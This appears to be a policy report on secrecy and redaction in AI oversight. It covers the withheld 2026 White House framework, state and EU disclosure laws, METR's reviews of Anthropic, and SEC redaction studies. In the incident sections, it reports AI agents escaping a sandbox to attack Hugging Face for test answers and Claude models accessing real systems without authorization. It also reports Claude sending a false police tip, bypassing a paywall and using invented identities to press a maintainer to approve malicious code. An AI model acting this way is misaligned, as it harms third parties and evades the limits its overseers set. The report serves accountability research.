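Companies may have reasons to take part anyway. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* suggests that early participants could gain credibility with national security agencies and influence the choice of "trusted partners", the organizations allowed to use a model before its general release. A developer with a large customer among the trusted partners could earn money from a model sooner.

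On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework, but refused to say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, went to the White House the next day to review it. Only companies at the meeting received the details, according to the Chinese business-news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The framework covers only models whose weights developers keep private.

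Federal policy has remained voluntary since then. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Two kinds of secret in one lawsuit

The Protect Democracy Project requested the framework's text under FOIA on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that selected companies know the rules while Congress, other developers and the public do not. It contrasts this secrecy with the disclosure that followed a serious incident in July, when AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*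 (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked the White House to release the framework.

The government redacted almost all of the first 132 pages it released. Marcus found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a federal clearinghouse through which companies share information about software flaws.

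On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied by letter that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter. No entry in the index describes GOLD EAGLE's terms.

| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds under FOIA | Whose secret? |
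|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; another statute; internal deliberation or legal advice | The government's |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice | The government's |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; another statute; confidential business information | Companies' customer lists and the government's choices |

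The government claimed the exemption for confidential business information only for the 28 messages. It said it had chosen the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. A rival could use such a list to approach the same customers, and an attacker could use it to find organizations with early access to a powerful hacking model. If a list became public, developers might well submit a shorter one next time.

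That argument does not apply to the seven-page framework, which describes what the government wants from companies. National security might justify hiding parts of it, for example if they would help an attacker avoid detection. But the order puts the test for which models count as "covered" in a separate classified process, and Protect Democracy did not ask for that.

A remark by an unnamed White House official also complicates the government's case. FOIA's national-security exemption covers only properly classified information, but in August, while defending the decision not to publish the framework, the official implied that it was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules allow even after a FOIA request if a senior official approves each document.

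The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which mainly protects information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. The customer lists seem closer to that purpose than rules that officials wrote themselves. The Act is also an unreliable basis for a promise to companies, because Congress let its protections lapse for about six weeks in the fall of 2025 and then extended them twice for short periods. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the government's arguments by early November.

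Keeping the rules secret makes it harder to judge the quality of what companies provide. Under the 2023 order, outsiders could not read companies' answers, but they knew the thresholds and the required subjects. If a later audit had counted the companies that omitted their red-team results, readers would have understood what the number meant. Under the 2026 framework, even if an audit found that every company had complied fully, the public would not know whether the government had asked for test results.

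The 28 messages are harder to divide, since each trusted partner is a company's customer but was also chosen by the government. If a bank gets a new model a month before its competitors, the public has an interest in knowing whether officials treated the banks fairly. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would help people judge that without revealing any company's customers. The government could also publish the partners' names after general release, when early access no longer gives anyone an advantage, though the AI company's rivals could still use the names to find customers.

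## What do the AI laws now in force let companies withhold, and what have they withheld?

The AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU are public, unlike the rules of the 2026 federal framework, so anyone can read what they let companies withhold. California's law and the EU's already apply, and the other two take effect in January 2027. Finding out what companies have withheld is much harder. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, because its staff have read confidential versions of documents that Anthropic also published. Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily, so these cases are only indirect evidence of how a company would fill in a compulsory report.

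### California's three channels

SB 53 covers a developer's published documents, confidential summaries and incident reports. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved.

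The company may redact both documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The developer whose improved hacking test raised a model's success rate from 15 to 60 percent could therefore publish the 60 percent and redact the method, with a note that the passage describes a proprietary testing technique, and would not have to show the method to anyone.

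The confidential summaries cover the risks of models that the developer uses internally. The developer must summarize "any assessment" it has made, but the law sets no minimum standard for an assessment. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that a rule of this kind gives companies a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all. In California, the published framework must cover internal use, so a developer that stopped assessing internal use would probably break its own public commitments. It could still do a less thorough assessment and send an accurate summary.

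An incident report needs only the four short items listed earlier, so the company does not have to disclose the cause, how long the incident went unnoticed, or any changes it made afterwards.

Officials may share incident reports with other state agencies and the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters to national security. If a summary described a model that could break into power companies' networks, the federal officials who protect those networks might never see it. The limit does reassure companies, since each additional office that holds a summary could leak it.

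### Where the full text stays

New York and Illinois followed California's model. The EU gives officials more information than these states do, and the public less. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the model's architecture, number of parameters and computing power, and to give these documents to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to give the office their full safety framework, and to publish a summary only where this helps assess or reduce the risk.

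| Term | California SB 53 | New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redacting published documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Follow California's model | Sensitive commercial information; protection of safety measures |
| Duty to justify | Describe the removed material and the reason, as far as secrecy allows | Follow California's model | None for the published summary |
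| Keeping the full text | Company, for five years | Follow California's model | Company, for ten years under the code |
| Who sees the full text | Nobody automatically | In Illinois, probably the yearly auditor from 2028 | AI Office |
| Public-records requests | Incident reports and internal-use summaries exempt | New York exempts both; Illinois receives summaries in confidence | Officials must protect trade secrets; EU access rules apply |
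| Sharing between agencies | Incident reports; no provision for summaries | Illinois limits sharing of summaries | Among EU and national authorities; with other countries under confidentiality agreements |

These choices affect how much hackers could steal. California's redacted passages stay with the company, so hackers who broke into the Office of Emergency Services would find only short incident reports and summaries, while those who broke into the EU's AI Office might find the complete safety frameworks of several competitors. The EU tries to limit the damage by telling officials to request only what they strictly need and delete it once they no longer need it. If the American chemical-security program had followed the same rule, the system that hackers reached in 2024 would have held far less than 16 years of files.

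However, an EU official can compare the public summary with the full framework. A Californian official would first need a reason to investigate, and would then have to use the state's general powers to demand documents.

The penalties also differ. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million per violation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. In the earlier example, full reporting created a 1 percent risk of exposing a $500 million training method, an expected loss of $5 million. If that developer has $20 billion in revenue, its maximum EU fine is $600 million, so a 10 percent chance that officials notice an omission creates an expected loss of $60 million. Full reporting would be cheaper even if the risk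 of exposure rose to 10 percent, an expected loss of $50 million. The Commission may never impose the maximum, but a much smaller fine would be enough to make full reporting cheaper.

### Redactions that nobody has to defend

Months before any of the state laws took effect, *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) criticized the bills then pending in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan for letting developers redact whatever they considered necessary to protect their trade secrets. The bills included no procedure for anyone to verify or contest those decisions.

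Part of the problem is that "trade secret" is a broad term. Hattingh points out that it can cover business strategies, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular ability. Courts usually decide whether something qualifies only when somebody sues. Until then, a company has an incentive to treat doubtful cases as secrets, and if nobody can test a claim, the law in effect presumes it is valid.

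Hattingh's other objection applies even if every company acts in good faith. Suppose a developer invents an efficient way to test for dangerous abilities, and a competitor could reproduce it after hearing the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the entire procedure, and the public would see a framework that claims the model is safe without explaining how the developer tested it. Penalties for overclaiming would not help, because the developer would not have overclaimed.

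The enacted laws provide some checks on redaction. California's grounds for redaction use the word "necessary", so its Attorney General could argue in court that a particular redaction was not. To do so, the Attorney General would need some idea of what had been redacted. Companies must describe and justify each redaction, which might provide that, although the law does not define a sufficient justification. Illinois will have independent auditors, but Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to decide doubtful trade-secret claims, which take evidence and legal argument to settle.

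Hattingh also thinks generous exemptions could be hard to withdraw, because companies could argue that years of unqualified protection had given them a reasonable expectation of secrecy, the kind of expectation that helped Monsanto and the tobacco companies. He therefore proposes a public-interest exception and a procedure for challenging redactions.

### The companies' case

Foreign competitors and criminals can read anything published on a website, and a trade secret is worth nothing once it is public. Hattingh himself accepts that AI companies have extremely valuable secrets and strong reasons to protect them. Developers also argue that publishing their methods would speed up everybody else, which is a safety concern if the field is already moving too fast, as many of them believe. This argument serves the developers' own interests, but Ding's model of laboratories that withhold warnings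 from rivals suggests it can be correct.

Letting companies redact trade secrets may also produce better documents than forbidding it. California's law on training data has no exception for trade secrets, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all responded to it in general terms. A company that can black out two sentences has less reason to make the whole page vague. Redaction also lets readers see that something is missing, which they can't tell from a vague sentence.

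Some information is dangerous to publish, whatever its commercial value. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August assessment of the dangers its models might pose, describes the system that monitors AI agents inside the company for misbehavior. The public version acknowledges that the system does not cover every agent and can be disabled in simple ways, but it omits the specific weaknesses. Anthropic wanted to keep them out of search indexes and future models' training data. A model that read about them could learn how to avoid the monitoring.

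### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times, and the material Anthropic withheld affected its judgment differently on each occasion.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. One problem was a survey of how staff used the model. The sample was small, and Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

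The miscounted answer looks like carelessness, and it protected no secret. But a reader of the summary could not have spotted the error, and California requires only a summary on internal use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the February report contained no specific redactions, although it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A company can therefore withhold a great deal without redacting anything, and a regulator that only counted redactions would miss it.

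The August report had a public and a private version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the report's claim that models pursuing aims their developer did not intend posed little risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples found only in the private version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

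Security explains these omissions well, since a list of what the monitor had missed would help anyone trying to evade it. But the omissions also made Anthropic look better, which security did not require. The company could have stated publicly that the withheld examples were worse than the published ones, as the METR reviewers in effect did.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

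The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

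METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Commercial secrecy does little to explain the public wording. A rival who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" learns most of what "about two" would reveal, and neither phrase discloses a method. A preference for the more comfortable description is a better explanation, although the published sentence was also consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. Nobody outside the company knows why it chose those words.

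### Most of the evidence, redacted

METR's largest study of Anthropic, published on November 5, is the clearest case of commercial secrecy. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

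METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms of the study let Anthropic redact any information that was not already public. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much the company's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

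Rivals would want all of this. If they learned which stage of training was holding Anthropic back, they could guess how long its lead would last. Learning which stage had improved most would tell them where to put their own researchers. Embarrassment is a poor explanation for withholding it, because Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely. Anthropic may soon sell shares to the public, so it could even welcome the news that it is speeding up.

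The redactions still leave the public with much weaker evidence than METR had. The main published evidence is a combined benchmark score, which METR estimates has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic has hardly accelerated, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Outsiders cannot tell how far the redacted evidence narrows the range, so they have to trust METR's judgment, as METR acknowledges.

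The withheld evidence may not be decisive either. METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that its private case for acceleration is stronger than its public one. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them, and he supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

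Midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The figures are commercially sensitive, but an unflattering ratio could also embarrass a company that presents itself as unusually careful. There is no evidence that either concern was the reason. Separately, a member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. AI companies fear that people who move between evaluators and AI companies will take secrets with them, but in this case the job discussions threatened METR's independence more than Anthropic's secrets.

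METR had also negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted parts. Readers therefore know the published evidence is incomplete and roughly what is missing. California's law requires a company to describe its own redactions, but no independent party reports whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind.

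METR had a different experience in a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control over the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions. That study asked whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, whereas the November study asked how quickly a company was improving its products. This suggests that companies withhold more when the evidence would help a competitor. But these are only two studies, and they also differed in other ways, including how long METR spent with each company.

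### Who edits the evaluators?

The terms of such studies are now in dispute. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. In October, people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

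The companies worried most that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew of earlier dealings, told Reuters that information a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

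Reuters' sources and the companies disagree about how much control the companies wanted over what outside evaluators publish. The sources said both companies had sought strict control until at least October 5, and one thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to review and approve reports by newcomers until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports and said it normally cuts confidential details and lets evaluators say so when the cuts are large.

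Protecting trade secrets is a credible reason for these terms, but it justifies some better than others. A company that must approve the whole report can block a damaging finding without giving a reason, while one that can remove only confidential details has to claim that the finding is a secret. Evaluators may also soften a report in advance because they depend on the companies for access. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect whether companies give it access again.

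### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access, through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

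Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report any of this. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws require deaths, injuries or very large financial losses. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents evaded restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But the accounts published by July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and the agents may have just used every means they could find. The exception for tests probably would not help OpenAI, because its test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

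The requirement of higher catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. An attack that injured nobody and did limited financial damage is far less severe than one that kills more than 50 people. A state lawyer could reply that agents able to escape a sandbox and attack a stranger's computers are a step toward such an event. But that reading might make almost any advance reportable, because most improvements in a model's abilities also raise the possible harm.

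A narrow legal definition therefore explains this gap better than secrecy, since OpenAI published the essential facts, however embarrassing, within days of Hugging Face's announcement. Arnold and Llerena see a circular problem in the law, because a company may have to know whether an incident involved deception or raised the risk before it must report, but officials need reports to find that out.

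A compulsory report might not have added much, because the law doesn't require answers to the questions the public still had: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI discovered the breach and whether anything similar had happened before. Commercial secrecy may explain some of the missing details, particularly about the unreleased model, but OpenAI could have left them all out of a report and still complied. Arnold and Llerena add that when reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

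### Incidents found months late

OpenAI's disclosure came quickly because Hugging Face had already noticed the attack, but Anthropic's incidents took much longer to come to light. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems three times during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. Anthropic found the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 test transcripts.

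That search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found no other case as serious.

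The seven-month delay looks like a failure of detection. Anthropic could not have reported an incident it did not know about, even with a promise of confidentiality. California's deadline would not have helped either, because it runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. A developer that searches its records less thoroughly will discover fewer incidents and have fewer deadlines to meet. The outside review helped regardless of what METR published, because Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing to hand them over.

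In October, Anthropic disclosed another group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police had marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*. Bot Mutiny lists another case, first reported by Axios, in which Claude, without being asked to, got around a paywall to collect Georgia vote counts for an internal statistics project.

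The false police tip involved no training method or business plan, so commercial secrecy cannot explain the delay. Slow detection explains at least part of it. Anthropic may also have been reluctant to tell a police department what its model had done, but there is no evidence of how long it knew before it spoke. The state laws would probably not have required a report unless somebody was hurt.

A government that runs its own tests does not depend on the company to define an incident or disclose it. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute published an account of its tests of Claude Mythos 5, in which the model was deliberately given internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it invented identities to press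 a volunteer who maintains software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to approve malicious code. The institute had the records itself and published its account eleven weeks before Anthropic published its own analysis in October.

### What California has told the public

California's Office of Emergency Services appears to have disclosed nothing about the reports it has received, not even how many there are. SB 53 does not require it to do so until January 1, 2027, when it must begin sending the Governor and the Legislature a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It does not have to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many companies sent one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) lists getting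 the government enough information about serious incidents as something California still has to work on.

The first yearly report will be hard to interpret, especially if the number of incidents is small. A count of zero for 2026 could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies read the definition narrowly, as OpenAI reasonably could have done in July, or that they have not yet discovered what happened. If the count is two or three, the office might publish very little about each incident, because there are so few frontier developers that even anonymous descriptions may be easy to match to a company.

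Outsiders cannot check the reports that companies file. Journalists and researchers know a good deal about the Hugging Face break-in, but they cannot ask the state for any report that OpenAI may have filed about it. Officials can read the reports, but they usually know only what the company has told them. Nobody has yet published a comparison of what a developer knew with what it told a state. The closest is METR's comparison of what Anthropic knew with what Anthropic published.

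## What do securities filings show about redaction?

American public companies have redacted parts of their mandatory filings for decades. The SEC publishes the filings with the gaps marked, so economists can count the redactions and study how investors react to them. Nobody can yet do this for the reports companies file under the AI laws.

Most of the research is about contracts. A public company must file its important contracts for investors to read, but its rivals can read them too. *Redacted* (2023), the SMU Cox business school's account of research by Anne Thompson, Oktay Urcan and Hayoung Yoon, mentions an agreement to sell aloe vera gel that specified prices, quantities and ingredients. A competing gel maker who saw the price could offer the customer a lower one.

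### How a company redacts a contract

Until 2019 a company usually had to ask the SEC's permission to redact a contract. It filed the contract with the sensitive terms removed and sent the SEC a paper application containing the full text. Companies can still use this route. Under the SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019), an applicant must name the FOIA exemption it relies on, justify how long it wants secrecy, explain why investors do not need the information, and agree that the SEC may share the information with other agencies and Congress. Staff review every application and can ask for narrower redactions. In fiscal year 2018 the SEC received 1,239 requests and granted 1,188, or about 96 percent, but a company may have had to restore some passages before staff agreed to the rest.

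The release of the information also had to threaten competitive harm, and the information could not be material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Yoon points out that these two requirements conflict, because information that would hurt a company if its rivals had it is likely to interest its investors.

Since April 2019, companies have been able to redact contracts they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without asking it first. They mark each redaction with brackets, put a notice on the first page and keep the original. SEC staff can later demand the original with an explanation of the redactions, and require the company to file a fuller version. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, and the consumer group Public Citizen warned that companies would redact more than the SEC would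 have approved. The SEC replied that its staff could still check the redactions.

The SEC dropped its competitive harm test in March 2021, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Argus Leader*. Companies can now redact information only if it is immaterial and of a type they treat as private (Cooley PubCo, 2020).

These changes made overclaiming harder to measure. Outsiders could previously compare the number of requests with the number the SEC granted. According to National Law Review, the SEC now publishes letters noting that it has opened and closed a review of a redacted contract, but not its staff's questions or the company's answers. A company that has to restore a passage does not have to explain why it is refiling the contract.

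A company that hides something investors needed to know can also face lawsuits. The main antifraud rule covers omissions that make a company's other statements misleading, but the Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone does not violate it. The law is stricter about registration statements, which companies file before selling shares to the public. Buyers can also sue if a registration statement leaves out a fact that the SEC's rules required, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

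California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its safety framework much as the SEC has let companies redact contracts since 2019. The developer decides what to remove, marks it and keeps the original. But SEC staff can ask for the original whenever they have doubts, and the SEC does not let a company redact material information, however secret it is, while California sets no such limit.

### What redaction costs the company

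Investors can see when a company has redacted a contract, and they seem to penalize it for doing so. Dealers leave a wider gap between their buying and selling prices when they fear that the other side of a trade knows more than they do. In *Redacted Disclosure*, Verrecchia and Weber (2006) found that the part of the gap due to this fear grew when companies redacted their contracts, and that investors traded the shares less. Companies in competitive industries and companies making losses were more likely to redact, while those issuing long-term debt were less likely to.

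Redaction is also linked to delays when companies first sell shares to the public. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) summarizes a study by Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson of 2,199 companies that went public between 1996 and 2011. About 40 percent redacted at least one important contract. These companies tended to be younger, spend more on research and face more competition than the others, and their listings took 13 days longer on average.

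The redacting companies also sold their shares more cheaply. Across the sample, the share price rose about 21 percent on the first day of trading, which means companies could have charged more. Redaction added about seven percentage points to that rise. For a company selling $100 million of shares, the first buyers would gain roughly $7 million more that could have gone to the company.

Companies accepted these costs, and those that redacted went on to have higher profits and faster sales growth than others in their industries. Their insiders also sold shares more slowly, so they probably did not expect the hidden terms to disappoint investors. But these results, like those of Verrecchia and Weber, are correlations. A young company with an unusual technology is hard to value even if it discloses every contract. The researchers controlled for other known influences on the first-day price,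 but they could not observe the same company with and without its redactions.

Verrecchia's 1983 model fits redaction in securities filings fairly well. In the model, companies withhold information when disclosing it would cost them more than investors' suspicion would. Investors can respond to missing information by paying less for a company's shares. A state office that receives a vague AI report doesn't have that option, so it would have to ask questions or impose penalties instead.

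### Secrets and bad news

Some companies redact to hide problems. In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, Bao, Kim and Su (2022) grouped requests for confidential treatment by how heavily investors were betting against the company's shares, compared with what its ordinary characteristics would predict. Companies that asked for secrecy when those bets were unusually high later performed worse, and their shares were more likely to crash in the following year. Companies that asked when the bets were unusually low later performed better, as one would expect if they were protecting valuable secrets.

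These companies had asked permission to redact, so SEC staff could read the full contracts. Staff can judge whether a price or a deadline looks important, but they may not know that the company's business is deteriorating. Similarly, an official reading a confidential AI report might recognize that a withheld method was valuable without knowing that the developer also withheld it because it had produced an embarrassing result.

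*Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) tested whether redacted information mattered to investors, using contracts filed from January 2007 to April 2019 and share prices for 253 trading days after each filing. Prices took longer to absorb information about companies with redacted contracts. Executives and other insiders also bought and sold more of their own company's shares right after it filed a redacted contract. If the hidden terms had been unimportant, knowing them should have given insiders no advantage. This evidence is indirect, since nobody outside the companies and the SEC saw the missing terms, and companies may redact more from their most consequential contracts.

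Changes in state law provide stronger evidence of cause, because they took effect at different times in different states. Yinghua Li, Yupeng Lin and Liandong Zhang (2018) studied a doctrine under which some state courts stop former employees from taking a job at a rival if the job would almost inevitably lead them to use their old employer's secrets. When a state's courts adopted this protection for trade secrets, companies based there became less likely to name their major customers in annual reports, compared with companies elsewhere. One explanation is that rivals could learn less by hiring a company's former employees, so its annual report became more valuable to them.

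Stephen Glaeser (2018) used a similar method to study the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that states adopted over several decades. According to Saavedra (2023), *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?*, Glaeser found that companies were more likely to ask the SEC for confidential treatment if they were in states with the law or if they relied on secrecy as a strategy. The second finding is only a correlation, since companies choose their own strategies. Saavedra also cites a 2022 study by Mirko Heinle and colleagues, which found that companies voluntarily disclose more about other matters when they redact mandatory filings. Similarly, an AI developer that redacted its testing methods from a report might publish more about something else, and the longer report could still be less useful to a regulator.

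Both legal changes affected what companies told the public. They cannot show what the same companies would have told an official in confidence.

### Did companies redact more after 2019?

After the SEC stopped checking redactions in advance in 2019, companies redacted 23 percent more often, according to SMU Cox. Companies that were profitable, spent heavily on research or filed many contracts were the most likely to start redacting. Thompson and colleagues also found more insider trading around redacted contracts, but stock prices did not take longer to reflect new information.

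Later research makes the increase look less certain. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Impact of Change in the Legal Definition of Confidentiality*, Alferov (2026) used a larger sample that covered the whole period until the rules changed again in 2021, and found smaller increases in redaction and insider trading. Dropping the test of competitive harm in 2021 did not lead companies to redact more often, and insider trading around redactions fell.

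Companies' reasons for redacting may matter more than how often they do it. Han (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Deregulating Confidential Treatments*, another dissertation, found that after 2019 redaction became less closely tied to competition and more closely tied to unnecessarily complicated annual reports. Companies that redacted more were later more likely to manage their earnings through real business decisions, such as cutting research to meet a profit target, and their auditors charged more. This pattern would fit companies using the new freedom to obscure things, but it could also arise if complicated businesses have more contracts worth hiding.

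The 2019 rule applied to nearly every company at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Many drug developers also went public in 2020 and 2021, and their licensing contracts often contain secret terms, which could have increased redaction without any company changing its habits. The evidence supports a modest increase at most, and some worsening in the reasons for redacting. It does not support the fear that companies will hide nearly everything once nobody checks in advance. But SEC staff could still ask for the originals and investors could still sue, so companies might behave worse under a weaker law.

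### Omissions without brackets

Companies can also omit information without marking a gap. Saavedra read by hand a large sample of loan agreements that limited the borrower's spending on buildings and equipment. Almost 73 percent withheld information, but fewer than 1 percent mentioned a request to the SEC. Usually the agreement referred to a separate letter containing the lender's fees, and the company never filed the letter.

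Saavedra obtained seven of these letters and estimated that the hidden fees cost borrowers an average of 1.11 percent of the loan a year. The average interest margin in the sample was 2.80 percent. On a $100 million loan, an investor would therefore see a margin of $2.8 million a year and miss another $1.1 million in fees. Seven letters are too few for a precise estimate, and some companies may have stayed within the rules by splitting the agreement into separate documents.

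The lenders seem to have wanted the fees redacted more than the borrowers did, because other customers who saw them could ask for the same terms. An AI developer could similarly hold information that belongs to a cloud provider or an outside testing firm, and its contracts with them might discourage it from reporting in full.

An official who counted only the brackets would miss these omissions, as with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

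### What hedge funds report in secret

Hedge funds and other private funds, by contrast, report to the SEC largely in confidence. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required their managers to supply information to help officials spot risks to the financial system. Since 2012, managers with at least $150 million in private funds have filed Form PF, which covers matters such as borrowing, trading partners and how quickly a fund could sell its investments. The law exempts the answers from FOIA, and the SEC publishes only combined figures.

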